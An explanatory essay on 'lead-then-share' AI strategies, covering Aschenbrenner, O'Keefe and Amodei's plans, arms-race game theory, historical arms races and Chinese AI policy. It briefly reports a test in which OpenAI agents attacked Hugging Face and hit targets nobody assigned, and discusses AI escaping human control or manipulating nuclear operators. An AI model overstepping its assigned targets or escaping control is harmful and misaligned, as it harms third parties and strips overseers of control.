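# The case against lead-then-share AI strategies: arms races, unverifiable intentions and hegemony

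## What lead-then-share strategies propose

A lead-then-share strategy is a plan to gain an advantage in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and then offer others the benefits in return for accepting a settlement. The leader is almost always the United States, together with allied democracies, and China is the rival whose acceptance matters most. The best-known versions appeared within five months of each other in 2024, and all three authors had worked at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

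The plan has three steps. First, the coalition gets ahead by building AI faster than its rivals and keeping scarce inputs such as computer chips from them. It then turns the lead into bargaining power, since a rival that cannot catch up has little to gain by holding out. Finally, it gives other countries access to advanced AI, or part of the revenue or products from it, if they meet certain conditions. Depending on the proposal, these are supporting democracy, obeying safety rules or giving up building the most advanced systems themselves.

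### Terms and tools

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human performance across nearly all of them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he defines it as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed.

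A lead in AI might matter more than a lead in, say, aircraft because of a feedback loop. AI systems already write much of the code for their successors, so the country with the best system may also improve it fastest and widen its lead. At the extreme, that lead could become a decisive advantage, large enough for the country to impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. Amodei suggests that AI might make this possible by finding and striking nuclear submarines, manipulating the people who operate nuclear weapons, or disabling the satellites that detect launches, though he concedes that these may not be feasible.

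Loss of control is a different danger. It means that people can no longer correct or stop an advanced AI system, whoever built it. This could happen even to the country that comes first in the contest.

The main tool for gaining the lead is export controls on chips. Training an advanced model and running it for millions of users both take huge numbers of specialised chips. American firms design the best of these chips, and a handful of companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands supply the factories and machines that make them. Since October 2022 the US government has restricted the sale of both chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main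 chip designer, will produce 4% as much computing power as its American counterpart Nvidia in 2026, and 2% as much in 2027.

The controls leak, however. Smugglers move chips into China, and Chinese firms can rent restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres because the law covers the sale of a chip but not its remote use. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close that gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it when Anthropic published its paper. Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the collected answers of a stronger one. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and blames the leaks for how short it is. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*, China Daily takes the success of Chinese models as proof that the controls have failed.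 The short lead fits both readings, and both sources have a stake in the question, Anthropic as a competitor of the Chinese firms and China Daily as a state newspaper.

### Three plans from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays, in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. He thought it plausible that AGI would arrive by 2027 and superintelligence soon after, and he compared the military value of a one-to-three-year lead to the advantage the US-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991. He expected the US government to take charge of AI development in a national project, and he proposed two groups of partners for it. The United States and its close allies would form a coalition to pool resources and talent, as Britain and the United States did for the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would receive the peaceful benefits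 of superintelligence and a promise that this coalition would not use it offensively against them. In return, they would not pursue their own superintelligence projects and would accept limits on uses with military value.

Aschenbrenner would make the offer to China once it is clear that the United States will win, because he reasons that Beijing will see only then that it has no better option. China would get a share of the benefits and a guarantee of non-interference in its affairs, and would accept a non-proliferation regime.

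The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe set out a more legal version a month later in "Chips for Peace", an article for the website Lawfare. Its members would commit to regulating the development of frontier AI (the most capable current models) at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems widely, especially with states that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. States that refused the rules would lose access to AI chips, much as the regulation of nuclear energy relies on control of enriched uranium. This leverage doesn't require military superiority, and the rules would bind the leading states as well as the recipients.

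Amodei's October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" gave the strategy its best-known form. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy automatically, so he argues that democracies must act to secure that result. His "current guess" at how to do this is an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly and denying adversaries chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to achieve military superiority, which he calls the stick. The carrot would be an offer to share AI's benefits with a widening group of countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's effort to promote democracy. As the group grew, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and eventually be better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior foe.

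In a footnote, Amodei credited the phrase to the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, and said the paper laid out roughly the same strategy. He hoped the outcome would be an "eternal 1991", in which AI would make lasting the conditions of the year when the Soviet Union dissolved and liberal democracy seemed to have no serious competitor.

All three authors had Atoms for Peace in mind as a precedent, the program under which the United States offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries from 1953. But they ask for different things in return. O'Keefe wants compliance with safety rules. Aschenbrenner wants rivals to abstain from building superintelligence and is ready to leave their governments in place. Amodei wants help in spreading democracy, which the Chinese Communist Party could hardly regard as a neutral condition. A Chinese leader might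 plausibly accept Aschenbrenner's terms and reject Amodei's, even if the lead were the same in both cases.

### The position in 2026

The first step has since received far more attention than the last. Amodei and Pottinger (2025), the latter a former US deputy national security adviser, urged the incoming Trump administration to establish "a historic advantage for the U.S. and the free world". Amodei published "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

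In the essay, Amodei ranks the actors who might use AI to seize power and puts the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) first, saying it has "hands down the clearest path to the AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". He calls it an "existential imperative" to keep the CCP from taking the lead in AI, and compares selling it chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He denies any animus against China and says the Chinese people are the most likely victims. Democracies come second, because AI could let a government turn its security forces on its own citizens with the cooperation of only a few people, and AI companies come fourth. He argues that a democratic coalition with "predominance" in powerful AI could defend itself against autocracies and contain them, and that a lead of a few years would leave time to build AI more carefully.

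Amodei proposes progressive taxation, philanthropy and an international taboo against AI-enabled repression, but does not repeat his 2024 proposal to offer AI's benefits to countries that back the coalition. He does not withdraw it either, and he refers readers back to the 2024 essay for the hopeful side of the story.

Anthropic's May paper goes further in the same direction. It sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead by 2028. In Anthropic's account of the second step, this lead gives the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade, and lets democracies obtain "favorable terms". The paper replaces the sharing in the 2024 plans with exports. Other countries adopt American AI, their business strengthens the coalition, and the stronger coalition extends the lead. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because the contest has no finish line. That is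 a sensible point, but it creates a difficulty for the original bargain. Aschenbrenner's offer to China is to be made when victory is clear, which never happens in a contest without an end.

Amodei changed his mind that year about slowing AI development, but not about keeping the lead. In January he had written that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable", and saw room for "a slight moderation" at most. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, hitting targets nobody had told them to attack. His plan has three parts: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and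 coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". He writes that pacing would not make the United States lose its lead.

Amodei's language on China remained harsh. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites "authoritarian", "grave danger" and "militarily existential", and doubts that China will negotiate with people who describe it that way. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports chip restrictions, protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. On this view, democracies may slow down only as far as their lead over China allows.

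Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the proposal. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump answered, "whoever wins AI wins". China Daily called the proposal an attempt to blunt China's advance and compared it to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, another state newspaper, saw it as a defence of Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). State media have their own reasons for saying so, but the strategy eventually needs Beijing's consent, and these first responses give little sign of it. In the United States, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial racing is dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to pace and was about to sell shares to the public.

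### Three neighbouring strategies

A strategy of plain dominance seeks the lead without promising to share the gains. The stated aim of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan offers to sell American chips, models and software as a package to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. But buying access does not give a country a share of the gains, and the plan treats exports as a way to keep rivals out of the market. American Global Strategies (2026), an advisory firm, likewise treats both innovation and worldwide adoption of American AI as conditions of winning. Anthropic's May paper is closer to the Action Plan than to "Machines of Loving Grace" when judged by whether it promises to share the gains.

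Mutual deterrence drops the idea of a leader. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a version in which each great power holds back from a bid for dominance because it expects the others to sabotage the attempt. Weeks earlier, in January 2025, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

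In a joint international project, members hold the technology in common from the start, so nobody has to trust a winner to share it later. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium of this kind, which would have the sole right to build the most advanced AI while everyone else observed a moratorium.

### Four objections

Arms-control scholars object that seeking the lead provokes the race it is meant to end. The objection holds only if China's effort depends on what the United States does, because American restraint gains nothing if China would build advanced AI at full speed regardless. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but still asks how Beijing would react to an overwhelming American advantage.

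Safety researchers say that racing makes developers less cautious. The physicist Max Tegmark calls the contest a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either finishes. This argument rests on two premises, that competitors cut corners under pressure and that loss of control is a serious possibility, and it applies regardless of who started the race. Anthropic accepts the first premise. It warns that companies in a neck-and-neck contest would release models without prudent safety measures, and concludes that the lead must be longer. On the second premise, Amodei holds that the risk is real but that nobody can show from first principles that it is probable. In his commentary *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz complains that Amodei dismisses the more pessimistic camp with the label "doomerism" and does not engage its arguments.

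International relations theorists object that outsiders cannot verify that a leading state means to share, and that a sincere government may lose the next election. This objection holds even if the race is slow and the technology is safe. It would fail if the leading state could make a commitment that others could verify and that would still bind it after it won the race.

Writers from the Global South, the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, compare the promise to share with hegemony and conditional aid. Their objection applies even if the leader keeps its word, because recipients would still get benefits on terms that someone else wrote. Kumari raises a similar worry that countries outside the US-China contest will lose influence over the rules. To answer this objection, a defender has to show that recipients would help write the terms, or that the old pattern of hegemony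 and conditional aid would not recur.

These arguments can fail separately, and some of them conflict. Anyone who fears American hegemony through AI assumes that Americans will keep control of it. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume this if AI becomes strong enough to override every other source of power. If the United States loses control, it can neither keep nor break its promise to share.

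## How seeking a lead can provoke a race

The claim that a bid for the lead provokes a race rests on an old idea, the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. The first state sees this as hostile and arms further. Both can end up poorer and more exposed, even though neither planned to attack.

### Jervis's two variables

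In the standard account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma's severity depends on two variables. The first is whether attacking is easier than defending. The second is whether outsiders can tell an offensive posture from a defensive one. For example, they can tell that a fixed fortress is defensive because it can't be used to invade a neighbour, but a tank division can either defend a border or cross it.

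The danger is greatest when offence has the advantage and offensive and defensive postures look alike. Waiting is then dangerous, and a peaceful state cannot show that it is peaceful. If defence has the advantage, states may still alarm each other, but they can wait more safely. If outsiders can tell the postures apart, a peaceful state can show its intentions by buying only defensive weapons, and an aggressor's purchases give others some warning. If defence has the advantage and the postures are also distinguishable, the security dilemma nearly disappears.

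Experts disagree about whether advanced AI will favour offence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to think it might. AI could help an attacker invent biological weapons or find a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers. It could also make possible a missile defence that stops every missile, which would let its owner attack without fear of retaliation. James Fearon, writing in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), expects neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect missile defence, because nobody could test such a system under real conditions and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random or disconnect them from networks.

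Fearon may well be right, but a government has to believe his argument to be reassured by it. Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders act on what they expect a technology to do. A government that thinks its rival will soon be able to launch a disarming strike has a motive to act, even if such a strike would fail.

AI looks bad for stability on the other variable. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also contributors to the volume, place AI in an arms-control "dead zone" because its civilian and military uses are often identical and spread throughout the economy. An inspector checking for weapons work would have to examine a country's military and commercial secrets. Rendall and his co-authors add that analysts can't count AI the way they count planes, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

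Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think superintelligence is an exception. A project to build it would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and the rest of the economy would not depend on it until it succeeded. They concede that this could change if developers learn to spread training over many sites or use far less computing power. A more immediate difficulty is that they have a separate state project in mind, whereas the companies at the frontier sell AI to the public while developing its successors. An outsider would struggle to tell where the ordinary business ends and the bid for superintelligence begins.

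Amodei openly calls for military superiority in his entente strategy, so Chinese planners don't have to guess whether American data centres have a military purpose. Knowing this could make them more likely to race.

### Firmness and weakness

Whether saying this is wise depends on the rival. In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis contrasted two models of how conflicts start. In the spiral model, usually illustrated by Europe before 1914, both sides mainly want security, but each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression. Firmness provokes the other side, so the remedy is reassurance. In the deterrence model, usually illustrated by Hitler after the Munich agreement of 1938, one side wants to expand and probes for weakness. Concessions invite further demands, so the remedy is strength.

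The spiral and deterrence models imply opposite policies, but the same evidence often fits both. If China spends more on AI after the United States restricts its access to chips, a believer in the spiral model sees a frightened state responding to pressure, while a believer in deterrence sees an ambitious state that the restrictions came just in time to slow down. Amodei's argument for keeping the lead relies mostly on the deterrence model, and his critics' argument on the spiral model. To make its case, each side has to show which kind of rival China is as well as describe the mechanism. The evidence on Chinese aims needs separate treatment.

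Some policies are reasonable under either model. Protecting AI systems from theft makes an aggressor's task harder and threatens nobody. A public campaign for military superiority makes sense only if the rival is already an aggressor.

### The race in numbers

Game theorists would call the spiral a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Each side prefers mutual restraint but races if it expects the other to race. Suppose the United States and China each choose between holding back and racing, with the following payoffs, the American payoff listed first.

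| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both countries do best if both hold back. A country that races alone gets a payoff of 3, because it gains an advantage but runs the risks of a hurried project. A country does worst if it holds back while the other races. Both holding back and both racing are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone.

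China's best choice depends on the chance, *q*, that the United States will hold back. On average, restraint is worth 4*q* to China and racing is worth 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*), or 2*q* + 1. Restraint is therefore better only if 4*q* > 2*q* + 1, which means *q* must be above one half.

If Beijing puts the chance of American restraint at 60%, restraint is worth 2.4 to China and racing 2.2, so China holds back. If an American president then announces a drive for supremacy and Beijing lowers its estimate to 40%, restraint falls to 1.6 and racing to 1.8, so China races. In its simplest form, the critics' argument is that such an announcement can make China race even though its preferences haven't changed and it would still rather see both sides hold back.

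The argument depends, however, on the payoff of racing alone. If that payoff is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 4*q* + 1, which is always one point more than restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 1 when they could have had 4. Neither an announcement of supremacy nor a promise of restraint changes this outcome, because China would race anyway.

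The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats the nuclear arms race as an example of a prisoner's dilemma. If building weapons costs 1 and the first country to have them can take 2 from the other, then a country that builds alone gains 1, whereas mutual restraint gains it nothing. The dispute is over whether the AI race has similar payoffs.

### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions of people who want to race to build superintelligence make racing a mistake. They borrow those assumptions for the sake of argument, and don't claim to know whether superintelligence is possible or how it would behave.

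One assumption is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. For that to happen, its military power would have to grow too suddenly for other states to keep up or intervene, and the gain would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The other assumption is that governments are well informed, reasonably rational and concerned above all with survival. A government that had not noticed the importance of superintelligence would have no reason to race for it.

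If both assumptions are true, China and Russia would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before it succeeded, since afterwards they could no longer deter the United States. An all-out nuclear attack would be suicidal, but they might judge that they could keep a cyber or conventional attack on data centres and chip factories limited. They might prefer the risk of American retaliation to the certainty of permanent subordination. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than governments do.

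They see three ways in which the United States might escape this danger, and reject each of them:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they would not be racing for it, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- It might hide how far it had got. But a project of this size uses too much energy, equipment and staff to stay secret.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But they would believe this only in a very close race, which leaves no time for safety.

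Espionage creates a similar problem, because China could erase the lead by stealing the American work and would have more reason to attack if it couldn't. Katzke and Futerman add that a race makes loss of control more likely and that even a controlled superintelligence would give a few Americans dangerous power. They conclude from these dangers that mutual restraint is better for each government than winning alone, which makes the game a trust dilemma.

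They also hold that restraint requires only modest confidence in the other side. In their illustration, on the reading that fits their text, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and restraint alone 0. By the same calculation as before, restraint is the better choice if the other side is more than one-in-nine likely to show restraint too, so inspectors would not have to catch every violation.

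The conclusion depends on those payoffs, and a government could easily see them differently. In another of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't build, it sees a 20% chance that China will, with results it considers equally bad. The United States therefore builds, knowing the risk to humanity. Inspections would have to bring the Chinese figure below 10% to change that decision.

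The argument also has less force against a country that only wants to stay somewhat ahead, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that pursuing a general technological advantage need not mean racing to superintelligence. The argument is fairly weak against O'Keefe's 2024 plan, which relies on control of chips. It is stronger against Aschenbrenner's plan to make China an offer it cannot refuse, because a lead large enough to leave China with no better option is also large enough to make China consider stopping it by force.

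### When racing pays

In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that may or may not end up racing to build AGI. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, loss of control or war between great powers.

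When its rival stays at the baseline, a country that accelerates improves its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. That improvement is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and it costs *c*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and a coordination game, with two stable outcomes like those of the trust dilemma, if the left side is smaller than *c*. Say first place is worth 10, second place 2, and *x* is one quarter. The improvement is then worth 2. If *c* is 1, both countries race. If *c* is 3, mutual restraint can last, though each country needs to put the other's chance of restraint above two thirds.

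If the rival is already accelerating, the danger doesn't affect the decision, since both countries will face it either way. Accelerating then only improves a country's chance of coming first. In this model, fear that the other side will race is enough to make a cautious government race, however dangerous it thinks AGI is.

The two analyses disagree less than their titles suggest. Katzke and Futerman think the benefits and risks of coming first are both enormous, because a technology that could overpower any army could also overpower its makers. Abraham and colleagues leave the size of each open and focus on what governments believe. If Washington and Beijing both believe the benefits exceed the risks, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If both believe the risks are greater, they can cooperate, provided each can check what the other is doing. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that governments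 may disagree about this, and that the payoffs may differ between countries.

The formula also shows that the two promises in a lead-then-share strategy have opposite effects on the incentive to race. The promise to share raises *B*, the value of coming second. If China believed it and *B* rose from 2 to 7, accelerating would gain China only 0.75, so restraint could last even if the cost of accelerating were only 1. But the promise of military superiority lowers *B*, because the loser can expect to take orders. Amodei's 2024 essay contains both promises. A defender of the strategy can fairly say that critics focus on the threat and ignore the offer to share, but the offer reduces the incentive to race only if China trusts it.

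A government also gains more from a final sprint the closer AGI seems. In an ordinary repeated game, two players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating in later rounds. Abraham and colleagues point out that the arrival of AGI would end the game, leaving no later rounds for punishment. Restraint is easier while AGI seems distant and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime.

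*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint not yet peer reviewed, also models how far one country is ahead of the other. It assumes, based on expert surveys, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, the countries have the strongest incentive to race when they are nearly level, which supports Anthropic's view that a close contest is especially dangerous. But a larger lead doesn't necessarily stop the other country from racing. In one scenario, the leader is far enough ahead to pause, and the country behind races to take advantage of the pause. Both countries hold back voluntarily only when both consider losing control of AI bad enough.

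### Would a rival really attack?

The danger of preventive attack helps keep the payoff of racing alone low. The less likely rivals are to attack, the higher that payoff is, and the closer the trust dilemma comes to a prisoner's dilemma.

Rendall and colleagues oppose racing, but they give several reasons to doubt that a country would attack to stop a rival's programme. Superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the programme. Above all, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over work that looks harmless. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that neither is likely to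 have good enough intelligence about the other's progress to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to strike.

History gives the doubters some support. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949 but did not attack the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it considered bombing China's nuclear sites but decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but none of these three countries had nuclear weapons.

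But Rendall and colleagues do not dismiss the danger of an attack. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war rather than let the Soviet Union improve its position. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also worry about Taiwan, which China claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A race could turn a crisis there into a war even if no one decided to bomb a data centre in California.

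*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, examines when AGI might tempt a state into war. According to the newsletter Import AI, it finds war most likely when leaders expect the first country to develop AGI to gain a decisive and lasting advantage. People who argue for racing often tell leaders to expect such an advantage. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive American response that would bypass the government's usual procedures. The exercises tested Americans, but there is no obvious reason to expect Chinese officials with the same belief to be less aggressive.

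Sarah Kreps, by contrast, argues in her chapter of the 2025 collection that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, and that a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Her argument favours openness more clearly than speed, but a government trying to protect a lead, and fearing theft, has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

### What past races show

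The United States built the first atomic bomb in a race against Germany, which had largely dropped out. German chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and refugee physicists reasonably feared that Hitler would use it to build a bomb. In June 1942 the German physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who concluded that a bomb would come too late for the war. The American army set up the Manhattan Project two months later. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had learned from captured papers that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued.

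The secrecy of the Manhattan Project kept the American lead from provoking Germany, but it alerted the Soviet Union, then an ally, and started a race. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet programme. Stalin approved a small one and turned it into a crash effort after Hiroshima, with help from spies inside the Manhattan Project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

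In the following decade, Americans twice raced against Soviet forces that were much smaller than they believed. At an air show in 1955, the Soviet air force flew the same few heavy bombers past the crowd more than once. American analysts then projected that the Soviet Union would have as many as 800 heavy bombers by 1960. Congress meanwhile gave the US Air Force some $900 million more than President Eisenhower had requested. In 1960, the Soviet Union had fewer than 200 heavy bombers, while the United States had more than 1,500 strategic bombers.

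The missile gap was larger still. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961 satellite photographs had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the usual count for 1960 is four. Khrushchev had encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles.

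The United States continued its build-up after the supposed gap had disappeared, and eventually deployed 1,054 intercontinental missiles. Now the Soviet Union was far behind. Historians still argue over how much this influenced Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba, compared with his wish to protect the Cuban government, but most include it among his motives. If they are right, American fear of an imaginary gap helped to create a real one, which contributed to the crisis that Rendall and colleagues cite.

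These cases were selected, so statistical studies are a better test of whether arms races usually lead to war. In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979), Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars once for each pair of countries. Paul Diehl corrected for this in a 1983 article with the same main title, and found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war. About three quarters of the wars had no such build-up before them.

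Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), whom Katzke and Futerman cite, improved the method in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*. They identified arms races among long-standing rivals without first checking whether a dispute had occurred, and found that races made both disputes and wars more likely. So there is probably a connection, though much weaker than Wallace's figures suggest. States also arm because they expect to fight, so it is hard to say how much of the danger comes from the race itself. The largest arms race in history, between the United States and the Soviet Union, ended without a war between them.

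Some rivals arm regardless of what the other side does. Germany rearmed in the 1930s while Britain was slow to respond. The United States stopped adding intercontinental missiles in 1967, but the Soviet Union carried on until it had about 1,600. In 1979 the US defence secretary, Harold Brown, complained to Congress that the Soviets built weapons whether America was building or cutting. He left out that the United States had been fitting missiles with several warheads each since 1970. Even so, simple action and reaction doesn't explain how many missiles the Soviets built.

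Officials in the Soviet biological weapons programme apparently thought they were keeping up with the Americans, although the programme's history looks like an even better case for the deterrence model. President Nixon gave up the American offensive programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, one of that programme's senior officials, wrote after moving to the United States that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon and had assumed that the Americans were still making the weapons in secret.

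## Whether China would race for advanced AI anyway

American restraint can slow a race only if China's effort depends partly on what the United States does. Judging whether it does means answering four questions separately: what China's leaders want, what Chinese companies want, what their chips and money allow, and how China has reacted to American moves. A company may aim for superintelligence while its government mainly wants better factories, and a government that wants superintelligence may lack the chips to build it.

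### What Beijing wants

China's main AI policy gives little sign that the country is racing to build superintelligence. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumer products and public administration, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. The plan does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Yi-Ling Liu points out in Transformer, and its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and deal with China's demographic problems. Liu adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need.

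Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want AI to make other industries more productive and are not trying to achieve AGI. He describes China as running several races of its own, including one for efficiency. Chinese developers design models that use only some of their parts for each word they process, and they store the models' numbers less precisely, so the models need less computing power. Another race is for adoption, which Chinese companies pursue by letting anyone download and run their models for free. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan also describes a race to put AI into cars, phones, delivery drones and robots, where China can draw on its manufacturing base.

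Chan told the committee that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for offence as well as defence. An army can use AI to find targets without AGI, so a neighbour could reasonably feel threatened even if China wins only the races Chan describes.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in September 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They added that it was unclear whether the top leaders even considered it desirable.

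About two weeks later, Johnson (2025) drew the opposite conclusion from much of the same evidence in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute. He argued that Beijing treats frontier research and wide adoption as parts of one strategy. In his account, adoption brings in money and public support, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. If he is right, China's enthusiasm for adoption doesn't show that it is indifferent to AGI.

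Johnson traces China's ambition to the New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017, whose research targets included theory and mathematical models for "general artificial intelligence". In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that AI was a strategic lever for taking the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025 he urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage".

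Johnson's strongest evidence comes from lower levels of government. The city of Beijing set up an institute for general AI in 2020 with the support of two national ministries, and in 2023 it adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". Anhui province has a three-year plan for general AI, and Shanghai launched a programme in April 2025. His account of the national leadership relies more on inference. He acknowledges that Xi didn't use the term in 2018, calls the 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, and treats the AI+ plan as adopting AGI because it promotes AI agents and large general models.

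Translation adds to the difficulty because, as Liu notes, the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which might just be software with many uses. Even people who mean human-level AI may not have the American approach in mind. Zhu Songchun, the head of Beijing's institute, doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI, and believes that a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world.

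National policy has nevertheless moved somewhat in Johnson's direction. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI and to its risks. The five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Liu rightly considers this wording cautious, but the omission of AGI from the AI+ plan is now weaker evidence than it was in 2025.

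The latest statements also make it harder to argue that the Chinese leadership doesn't take superintelligence seriously. In mid-November 2026, an article in the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers take the article as the journal's own view, but it doesn't call for a slowdown. If Xi and his colleagues come to share its view, they will have new reason to fear both losing control of AI and the United States reaching superintelligence first.

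Beijing has a particular reason to dislike the first of these outcomes. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes a Chinese vision in which AI stays under human control and does not train itself into a superintelligence that escapes it. In practice, human control in China means control by party bodies. The party has spent decades preventing rival centres of power from forming, so it would be taking a large risk by building a superintelligence that could become one.

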